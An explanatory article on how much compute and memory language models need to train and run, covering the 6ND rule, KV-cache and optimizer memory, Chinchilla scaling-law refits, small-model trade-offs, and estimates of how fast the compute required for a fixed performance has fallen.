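# How much hardware and memory a given level of AI performance needs, and whether a smaller start can suffice

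## Compute, memory and the meanings of a small start

The AI systems behind today's chatbots are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. A language model's input and output are tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. To train the model, engineers feed it a great deal of text, measure the error in its prediction of each next token, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Running the finished model, called inference, produces one token after another without changing the parameters. Both training and inference require arithmetic and enough memory to hold the numbers. The amount of each needed for a given level of performance affects who can build a capable system, and whether someone could do so starting with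 modest hardware.

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Memory is measured in bytes of eight bits each. Its capacity determines whether a model fits on a machine, and its bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second, often determines how fast the model runs.

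### Counting the arithmetic

Nearly all the work in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, is matrix multiplication. Each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the product goes into a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so a token's trip through the network (the forward pass) costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much the error would change if each weight changed a little. These rates of change are the gradients. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass because, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025) explains, training needs gradients for each layer's inputs as well as for its weights. Two plus four makes six:

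C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), where N excludes the embedding tables, which turn tokens into numbers.

The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, ignores attention because it typically takes less than 10% of the total compute. Leaving it out is safe only for short texts. Llama 3-70B, an openly released model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. By the formula in *CWM*, attention adds about 4% to its training compute per token when the training texts are 4,096 tokens long. At about 107,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as all the weights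 together.

*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, calculates the compute needed to train the same model. It multiplies 6 by 70 billion parameters and by roughly 15 trillion training tokens to get 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One TPU v5p, a Google AI chip, would need 435 years to do this at its full theoretical speed. A cluster of 8,960 such chips, running at a more realistic 40% of that speed, would need about 44 days.

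Running the model needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 140 billion FLOP, for each token. The training run therefore took as much arithmetic as producing 45 trillion tokens would.

A mixture of experts is a network with many parallel blocks (the experts), only a few of which work on any one token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, therefore counts 2 FLOP per *active* parameter. This design reduces the arithmetic but not the memory capacity required, since the next token may use any of the experts. When a machine serves many users at once, their tokens together use almost every expert at every step.

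### What has to sit in memory

To run a model, a machine must hold its weights in memory. The memory needed depends on how many bits are used per weight. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, 70 billion weights take 140 GB. Quantization, or storing the weights with fewer bits, reduces that to 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. The research group Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits, which are less precise but need less storage and compute.

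The machine must also hold the key-value cache. For every token it has processed, the model keeps two lists of numbers in each layer, the keys and the values, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. The size per token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. For Llama 3-70B that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 327,680 bytes. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that a single text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB of cache. That is more memory than the 4-bit weights need, and every user needs a separate cache.

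Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers also shrinks it, to 5.3 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens according to *How To Scale Your Model*. Newer designs can shrink the cache further. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B adds only 65,536 bytes per token at 16 bits, because just 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. That is a fifth of Llama's figure, partly because Qwen is a smaller model.

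Training a model takes far more memory than running it. The standard account, in *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), assumes mixed precision (most of the arithmetic in 16 bits, the bookkeeping in 32) and a popular optimizer called Adam. An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights, and Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter to do this, one of the gradient and one of its square.

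| What the memory holds | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

So a model that needs 140 GB of memory to run needs about 1.1 TB to train, not counting activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the same eightfold ratio for GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up 3 GB, and training it takes at least 24 GB.

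Training can use less memory than the conventional 16 bytes per parameter, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. In *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) leave out the second copy of the weights and count 12 bytes, or 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compress the optimizer's averages to 8 bits and need 7 bytes, or 5 if the program discards each gradient as soon as it has used it. At 7 bytes, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 490 GB. They found no measurable loss of quality, but they tested the method on standard vision and language benchmarks and on fine-tuning (further training) an 8-billion-parameter model, not on training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch.

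Doing the arithmetic in fewer bits does not automatically reduce memory use, either. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) notes that conventional 8-bit training keeps three copies of the weights, at 32, 16 and 8 bits, and describes a way to drop the 16-bit copy.

The remaining item is activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Their size depends on how much text the machine processes at once. For a GPT-style network, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derive

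bytes per layer = sbh(34 + 5as/h)

where s is the length of each text in tokens, b the number of texts, h the width of the network and a the number of attention heads. With the dimensions of Llama 3-70B (whose layers differ somewhat, so this is rough), a single text of 4,096 tokens comes to about 520 GB. Most of that is attention's table of how each token relates to each other token.

Training doesn't require storing all the activations at once. Engineers usually discard most of them and recompute them during the backward pass, which took 30–40% more time in the NVIDIA team's own runs. They can also split a batch of text into slices and process them one at a time. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a batch of 4 million tokens needs 20.9 terabytes for saved activations, with four saved results per layer. On the same assumptions, processing one 4,096-token text at a time needs about 21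 gigabytes. Activations can take far more memory than everything else, but they are also the easiest item to reduce if longer training is acceptable.

### One data-center chip and one gaming card

The SXM version of NVIDIA's H100, a data-center chip that is no longer the newest but is still a common point of comparison, has 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 32 GB for that gaming card, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* gives its bandwidth as up to 1.8 terabytes per second. The table divides the memory a 70-billion-parameter model needs, excluding activations and cache, by the capacity of each chip.

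| Task | Memory | H100 chips | RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 16 bytes per parameter | 1,120 GB | 14 | 35 |
| Train, 7 bytes per parameter | 490 GB | 7 | 16 |
| Run at 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | 5 |
| Run at 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 | 2 |

The 4-bit model is 3 GB too large for the gaming card. It fits on the H100 and leaves 45 GB free, just enough for one text of 128,000 tokens.

Speed is a separate question from whether the model fits in memory. In Erdil's simplest model, the time per token is the longer of the time to read all the weights from memory once and the time to do the arithmetic. For a single user of the 4-bit model on an H100, reading the 35 GB of weights takes about 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak 16-bit speed. The arithmetic units are therefore idle almost all the time, and faster ones would not raise the limit of around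 96 tokens per second.

Batching, or serving many users together, spreads the time spent reading the weights across those users. Singh estimates that on an H100 with 16-bit weights, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at about 295 users. Users don't share caches, so batching doesn't reduce the time spent reading each user's cache.

The gaming card has 40% of the H100's memory but more than half its bandwidth, so a model small enough to fit on both would run about half as fast on the card. For a single user, memory capacity limits the card more than bandwidth does.

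### What counts as the same performance

All these figures are for a model of a given size. Estimating the compute and memory needed for a given *performance* requires first choosing a performance level, and there are a few ways to choose one.

Kaplan and colleagues measured performance by the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Loss has the advantage of improving smoothly with model size, but it improves slowly. In their fits, lowering the loss by a tenth took about four times as many parameters, so a small change in the target loss greatly changes the model size needed. They also caution that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens, so the raw losses of two models that use different tokens are not directly comparable.

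A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, is closer to what people want from a model. Yuan and colleagues test their model on MetaMathQA, a set of about 395,000 mathematics problems, and count the final answers that exactly match the reference answers. But a small network trained mostly on mathematics might match a much larger general model on such a test but do far worse on everything else, including loss on ordinary text. Benchmarks also have a top score, and once two models are near it, the test can no longer distinguish them, even if one is ten times the size of the other.

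A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. A model that is good at only a few tasks is therefore less likely to appear generally capable, but the score depends on which benchmarks the index includes and how it weights them. A claim that a small model "matches" a large one can be true on one measure and false on another, even if both measurements are correct.

### Four questions about starting small

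"Could a capable AI start small?" can mean at least four things:

1. Can training begin with a small network, which then grows?
2. Can the finished network be small?
3. Can a small machine run the finished network?
4. Can a small machine train it?

Llama 3's smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, shows why the different meanings of a small start should not be treated as interchangeable, as they often are. The finished network takes 16 GB at 16 bits, so a gaming card runs it comfortably. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, which would keep one H100 busy for 23 years at its theoretical peak and for nearly 60 at 40% of it. The chip has enough memory for this, since the training state comes to 56 GB at 7 bytes per parameter. None of these figures show whether training could have begun with an even smaller network. A network that began small and grew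 to 70 billion parameters would need the same 140 GB at 16 bits at the end as one that had that size from the first step.

A server with a single AI chip can have enough memory to train a large model, though how long the training takes is a separate question. Yuan and colleagues keep the weights and the optimizer's averages in the server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper per gigabyte than the memory on an AI chip. The server sends only the weights to the chip, one layer at a time. The chip sends back the gradients, and the server's own processor updates the averages and the weights. With one H200 (a successor to the H100, with 141 GB of memory) and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, they train models of up to 120 billion parameters.

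They are meant for post-training, which adapts an existing model and takes comparatively little computation. On a related chip, with a model of 32 billion parameters, the system sustained a little over 250 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, the original training of Llama 3-70B would take about 800 years. According to How To Scale Your Model, 225 of Google's chips have enough memory to train Llama 3-70B but would take nearly five years, while 8,960 would take 44 days. Developers build clusters of the larger size for computing speed rather than memory.

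The evidence on these questions varies widely in kind. Some researchers train dozens of models of different sizes and fit curves to the results, or remove one improvement at a time from a training recipe to measure its effect (an ablation). Others survey models that companies have released and look for trends. Others measure how much a network can store, or experiment with enlarging small networks and cutting down large ones. Chip specifications and physics provide further limits, and the human brain is a working example whose needs people can roughly estimate. Controlled experiments are the best guide to cause and effect, but they tend to be small. The largest models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, for example, had 1.5 billion parameters. Surveys include the largest models, but they make it hard to separate the effects of better methods from those of better data or more money.

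## What scaling experiments say about the smallest sufficient model

Scaling-law experiments are the most direct evidence on how small a network can be and still reach a given loss. Researchers train networks of many sizes and fit a formula to their losses. They can then use the formula to estimate the losses of networks that nobody has trained, including the smallest one that would reach the given loss.

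The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.97 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

### Kaplan's advice and its correction

Kaplan and colleagues trained their networks on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that a network's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The number of parameters is therefore a fair measure of how large a network must be to reach a given loss. They advised anyone with ten times more compute to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) both fit this pattern, with each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

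Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained a range of model sizes at each, giving smaller models more text so that every run in a group used the same compute. In each group, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. All three methods indicated that size and text should increase in about equal proportion as the compute budget grows. At the scale of their largest model, this works out at around 20 tokens per parameter.

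"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" recommends training smaller models on more data for a given amount of compute. It tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task tested, with a quarter of the parameters.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) investigated why Kaplan and colleagues had recommended such large models. They reproduced the older result and then corrected its causes one at a time, over more than 900 training runs. In the original setup, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.84. Counting the arithmetic in the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening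 phase in which training takes small steps, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap between the two laws to how parameters were counted. With five networks of under 5 million parameters, they got an exponent of 0.74 when they left out the embedding tables and 0.49 when they counted all parameters. In the larger runs by Porian and colleagues, the counting error explains only a little over a third of the gap. Both teams reject Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation that the older runs used the wrong schedule for reducing the size of the training steps.

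### The minimum size

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, where A sets the scale of this term and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows. B/D^b is the loss added by the finite amount of training text, where B and b play the same roles.

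The formula implies a minimum size for any target loss. As D grows without limit, the text penalty goes to zero and leaves L = E + A/N^a. Even then, A/N^a can be no larger than L − E, so

N ≥ (A/(L − E))^(1/a)

With any real amount of text, N has to be larger than this. The result depends heavily on whose constants are used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and refitted the formula.

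| | Published constants (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's size penalty | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla's text penalty | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Smallest network with that loss | 2.9 billion | 10.7 billion |

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above E, about half from its limited size (the size penalty) and half from its limited text (the text penalty). Unlimited text would remove the text penalty, so a smaller network could match Chinchilla's loss with a size penalty of 0.157. Dividing 482.01 by 0.157 and raising the result to the power 1/0.3478 gives 10.7 billion parameters, which is smaller than Chinchilla by a factor of 6.5. With the published constants, the factor is 24. Chinchilla's size penalty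 is nearly the same in both fits, but its text penalty is twice as large with the published constants, so extra text can make up for a greater reduction in size.

The refit is more reliable than the published constants. The program that produced those constants stopped before it found the best fit, as the original team has since confirmed, and rounding the exponents made the fit worse. The published constants also imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the refit gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports another fit, with constants that put the minimum at 10.9 billion. It uses the same recovered data, so it checks the fitting but not the data.

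### Why the minimum is uncertain

Nobody has measured E, the loss that remains in the formula when both penalties reach zero. The minimum depends on the small difference between E and the target loss. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03. Raising or lowering E by that much, with the target loss and the other constants fixed, puts the minimum anywhere from 6.5 to 20 billion parameters. This test is crude because the constants would really shift together, but the choice of data has a similar effect. The refit leaves out five training runs that used very little text for the size of the model. When Besiroglu and colleagues include them, the resulting constants put the minimum at 22 billion.

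The calculation also goes far beyond the experiments. No run in the data used more than about 500 billion tokens, so even Chinchilla's loss in the table is an extrapolation, and the minimum assumes infinite text. Fits of this kind can be very unstable. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, for training runs on Wikipedia text, A was 4.26 million when fitted to one selection of runs and 239 when fitted to another. A different exponent can offset much of that difference within the range of the data, but there is no reason to expect it to do so outside that range.

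The formula itself might be wrong. It adds the two penalties separately, which assumes that the benefit of an extra parameter doesn't depend on the amount of text. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula in which size and text interact. On one large set of runs, the older formula's error in predicting larger networks was about three times as high, but the two formulas did about equally badly on the most distant predictions. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also finds systematic bias in the valley method. The 2022 formula remains common, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this way of fitting it as widely used.

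Even a perfect fit would only give the minimum for one way of building and training a model. Hoffmann and colleagues used ordinary transformers and the methods of 2022, on text that the networks mostly saw once. Better methods can lower the loss at the same size and compute (researchers call the saving a compute-equivalent gain), and would presumably lower the 10.7-billion-parameter minimum too. The shape of the curve is a more reliable finding than that number. Training on more text can replace some parameters with little extra compute, but each further cut in parameters takes more extra compute than the last.

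### Replacing parameters with training text

The refitted formula gives a price for each step down in size at Chinchilla's predicted loss:

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1.4 trillion | 1× |
| 35 billion | 70 GB | 3.6 trillion | 1.3× |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 16 trillion | 3.3× |
| 12 billion | 24 GB | about 1,300 trillion | about 160× |
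| 10.7 billion | 21 GB | unlimited | unlimited |

Matching Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP of extra training. The smaller model then saves 70 billion FLOP on every token it processes, so it uses less compute overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A 20-billion-parameter model would need about as much training text as Meta used for Llama 3, and a 12-billion-parameter model would need some eighty times more than that. If the formula holds, a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the smallest Llama 3, could not reach Chinchilla's loss with Chinchilla's methods, no matter how much of the same kind of text it was trained on.

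The cleanest direct test is still one from 2022, in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained two networks with the same proportions on 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to what Kaplan and colleagues would have advised, and was trained on about 35 billion tokens. The other had 2.80 billion parameters, was trained on about 60 billion tokens, and reached a lower loss. The larger network was too big for its compute budget, so a network 40% smaller could do better with the same compute and more text. Chinchilla's win over Gopher shows the same effect at a larger scale, though those two models also differed in their optimizer and in how they split text into tokens.

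Training a model smaller than the best size for the budget takes more compute to reach the same performance, but many developers do it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as a common choice for models that will serve many requests, since the smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Replacing parameters with computation when answering

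A small model can also make up for its size by doing more work on each question. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, revise a draft, or simply try many times. Repeated tries are the easiest to analyze. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly on one try, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a small model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, 27 tries give it a 75% chance of at least one correct answer, but if its chance per try is 0.01%, they give it only about 0.3%. Repetition therefore helps a lot on questions the model sometimes gets right and is nearly useless on those it almost never does.

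In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared networks of up to 901 million parameters, giving each the same budget for training (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and for answering (2 billion FLOP per token). On LAMBADA, a task in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the best network with a conventional ratio of training text to size scored 27.3%. It had 455 million parameters, so the budgets allowed about 9 billion training tokens and about two tries per question. A network with only 37 million parameters could use about 115 billion training tokens and 27 tries, and it scored 49.9%. Small networks with extra training outscored the conventionally trained ones on all eight tasks.

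That cuts the model's size twelvefold without increasing total arithmetic. The approach also suits a small machine, because a single user leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. The machine can therefore run many tries in parallel in little more time than one takes, as long as the extra key-value caches fit in memory.

A question counted as solved if any try was correct, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which try that was. This matters a great deal for open questions, though it may not for a computer program with good tests or a proof that software can check. Allowing 27 guesses at a missing word is also lenient. Some of the wins were tiny in absolute terms, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The experiment changes training length and the number of tries together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Every network had under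 a billion parameters, so applying the result to a model of Chinchilla's size is an extrapolation.

### Replacing computation with memory

Mixture of experts reduces the number of active parameters, not the total. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a scaling law for such networks and varies their sparsity, roughly the share of the network that any one token skips. At each of five compute budgets, higher sparsity lowered the best achievable loss and the optimal number of active parameters. But it also raised the optimal total number of parameters, which makes it a poor choice when memory is limited.

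Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, show that the exchange isn't always so one-sided. They trained more than 280 models, with up to 5 billion total parameters, and fitted a formula that includes the number of experts. For a training budget of 10²² FLOP, the formula predicts that the best ordinary network has 18.8 billion parameters and is trained on 89 billion tokens. With 32 experts, it predicts an optimum of 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens.

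They then compared networks with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same training compute. One was an ordinary network and the others had two or four experts. Over a range of budgets, the networks with experts reached a lower loss while using 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token. Their loss was lower because using fewer parameters per token let them train on more text with the same compute. So a mixture of experts can beat an ordinary network that needs just as much memory for its weights.

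The advantage disappears when compute is plentiful and memory is tight. For a gaming card with 24 GB, the formula favors 16 experts at a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP, 4 at 10²², and an ordinary network at 10²³. With 80 GB, it favors an ordinary network at 10²⁴. These predictions go well beyond the models that Ludziejewski and colleagues trained, but the trend makes sense, because once the budget is large enough to train an ordinary network on all the text it can make good use of, it helps to use every parameter on every token. Someone who wants the strongest possible model on a small machine, and has enough compute for a long training run, should probably not use experts.

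### From loss to tasks

Loss is a good guide to average ability. Kaplan and colleagues found that when a network improved on the kind of text it was trained on, it improved about as much on books and Wikipedia. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a collection of varied text, and did better on most tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

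Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also did worse on 4 of 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. The overlap in math and logic might be a pattern, or just noise in a few small tests. Either way, a smaller model that matches a larger one in loss can still be worse at the task its user needs. Tests of factual recall are an obvious place to look for such gaps, because facts take up room in the network.

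The size of a change in loss is also a poor predictor of how much a benchmark score will change. On the Pile's general web text, Chinchilla's loss was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's, yet it made 19% fewer errors on MMLU. Average accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. It stays near the level of guessing, climbs steeply, and then flattens out near the top, so the same small improvement in loss can raise accuracy a lot or hardly at all. The curve also differs from task to task, so a smaller model with slightly higher loss could do almost as well on one task but much worse on another.

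Finally, the formulas describe a model before any further training. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on SciQ, a set of science questions, the best score among the small, heavily trained ones rose from 1.2% to 56.1%. A formula fitted only to the loss from the original training could not have predicted this increase.

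## How fast the training compute for a fixed performance has fallen

Training methods have improved since the experiments of 2022, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute each year. But the companies with the strongest models keep spending more.

### Rising budgets and falling requirements

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 (released in July 2025). That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Over a longer period, Epoch estimates growth of four to five times a year. There seem to be no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the growth has continued.

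The compute used to train the best models can rise even as the compute needed for any fixed level of performance falls, because developers keep training better models. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for any given result threefold each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5 times. A developer could then match last year's best model with a third of the compute. If it instead uses 4.5 times as much compute as last year, it gets a result that would have taken 13.5 times as much with last year's methods. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute.

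Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level of performance that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods give the developer with the largest compute budget. Catch-up progress is easier to observe, since it only requires comparing the training compute of an earlier model with that of later models that match it. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with a 2023 budget, which nobody has tested. Catch-up may well be faster, because a follower knows that the result is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs. It is also the more relevant rate for judging whether modest hardware could reproduce an existing capability.

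### A trend through a decade of language models

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. In the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper, so that near-identical models wouldn't count as independent evidence.

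They then added time to the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = A/(N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)))^a + B/(D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)))^b

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The rate at which better methods make each parameter more effective is g, and h is the corresponding rate for training text. A newer network therefore performs like an older one that has more parameters and was trained on more text. The formula usually leaves out the unavoidable loss E because the data are too noisy to estimate it.

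Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. For example, if the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the tokens needed every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

The team tried about 90 variants of this formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred variant, the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

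The abstract of the version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. This is wider than the preprint's 95% interval, even though a 90% interval is normally narrower, because the analyses differ. The preprint's interval comes from the preferred formula alone, while the conference version's matches the pooled results of many formulas, which have a median of 7.5 months and run from 1.7 to 22.5. The wider interval therefore includes uncertainty about which formula is right. The conference paper labels some of these figures inconsistently. Its main text calls the pooled interval 95% and gives the preferred formula a median of 6.1 months, whereas a figure legend gives 6.1 to the pool and 7.5 to the preferred formula.

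If the training compute needed for a fixed performance halves every 2 to 22 months, it falls by a factor of 1.5 to 64 each year. The team doubts the fast end of that range. A factor of three a year is a fair central estimate, but these data can't rule out a rate twice as fast.

In the same fit, better methods account for about 19% of GPT-3's advantage over a language model from 2012, with 17 points from better use of training text and 2 from better use of parameters. The rest came from more parameters and more text. This suggests that a decade of progress reduced the text a network needs much more than the size of the network, so the outlook for a small finished model is less encouraging than the headline rate implies. The split is rough, however, and the method can't distinguish better use of text from better text.

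Progress was also uneven. The transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI estimates that the correction Hoffmann and colleagues made to the balance of model size and training text was equivalent to another 8 to 16 months of progress. How far the compute falls over the next two years depends a good deal on whether there is another advance of this kind.

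Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold reduction in the training compute needed for a fixed performance. No comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction. Some older methods worked relatively well at small scale, and some newer ones may help only at large scale, so Epoch AI warns against naively applying the result to small training budgets.

### Estimates from newer benchmarks

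Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test, and the 2024 study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so the scale can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

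They then relate capability to compute:

C = k × ln F + b

Assume that a model's capability rises by k when its training compute is multiplied by e, and that better methods raise its capability by Δb in a year at the same compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k) that year.

k is hard to estimate because models with more compute tend to be newer, and newer models also use better methods, so a capability gain over time could come from either. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already named this as a limitation of the 2024 study. The 2025 team therefore estimated k within three families of Meta models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because the models in a family share their data and methods and differ mainly in compute. This gave an average k of 0.168, and the training compute needed for a fixed performance fell by a factor of about 6 a year. For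 models with the best methods at any time, rather than the highest capability, the estimate was a factor of 9 a year.

The estimated contribution of better methods depends heavily on k. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale. If their compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, compute accounts for k × ln 4.5 of that gain, and better methods account for the rest.

| k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Implied yearly cut in compute |
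|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5 times |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6 times |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22 times |

The three values of k come from Llama 2, the average and Llama 3.1. A smaller k raises the answer in two ways, because it attributes more of the gain to methods and makes each unit of gain equivalent to more compute. This shortcut comes close to the published figures for the two families, 4 and 20 times a year. Each family has only four models, so the central estimate is based on just twelve models, and Ho, Denain and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50 times a year. They found the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but saw no strong reason to drop it.

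### Following the cheapest models

Researchers can avoid k by listing each model that reached a given benchmark score with less training compute than any model before it, then drawing a line through those models. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, did this for models from 2023 to 2025. The scores came from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index, which averages ten benchmarks, and the compute estimates came mostly from Epoch.

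Each score level has its own rate of decline in training compute. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. The researcher's overall estimate was about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, which explains part of the saving. It also reasons at length before answering, and it wrote so many more tokens that it cost more to run than the older model. Some of the compute had therefore moved from training to answering. This shift can't explain the rest of the saving entirely, because the two models also had similar scores on a different set of tests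 before any training in reasoning.

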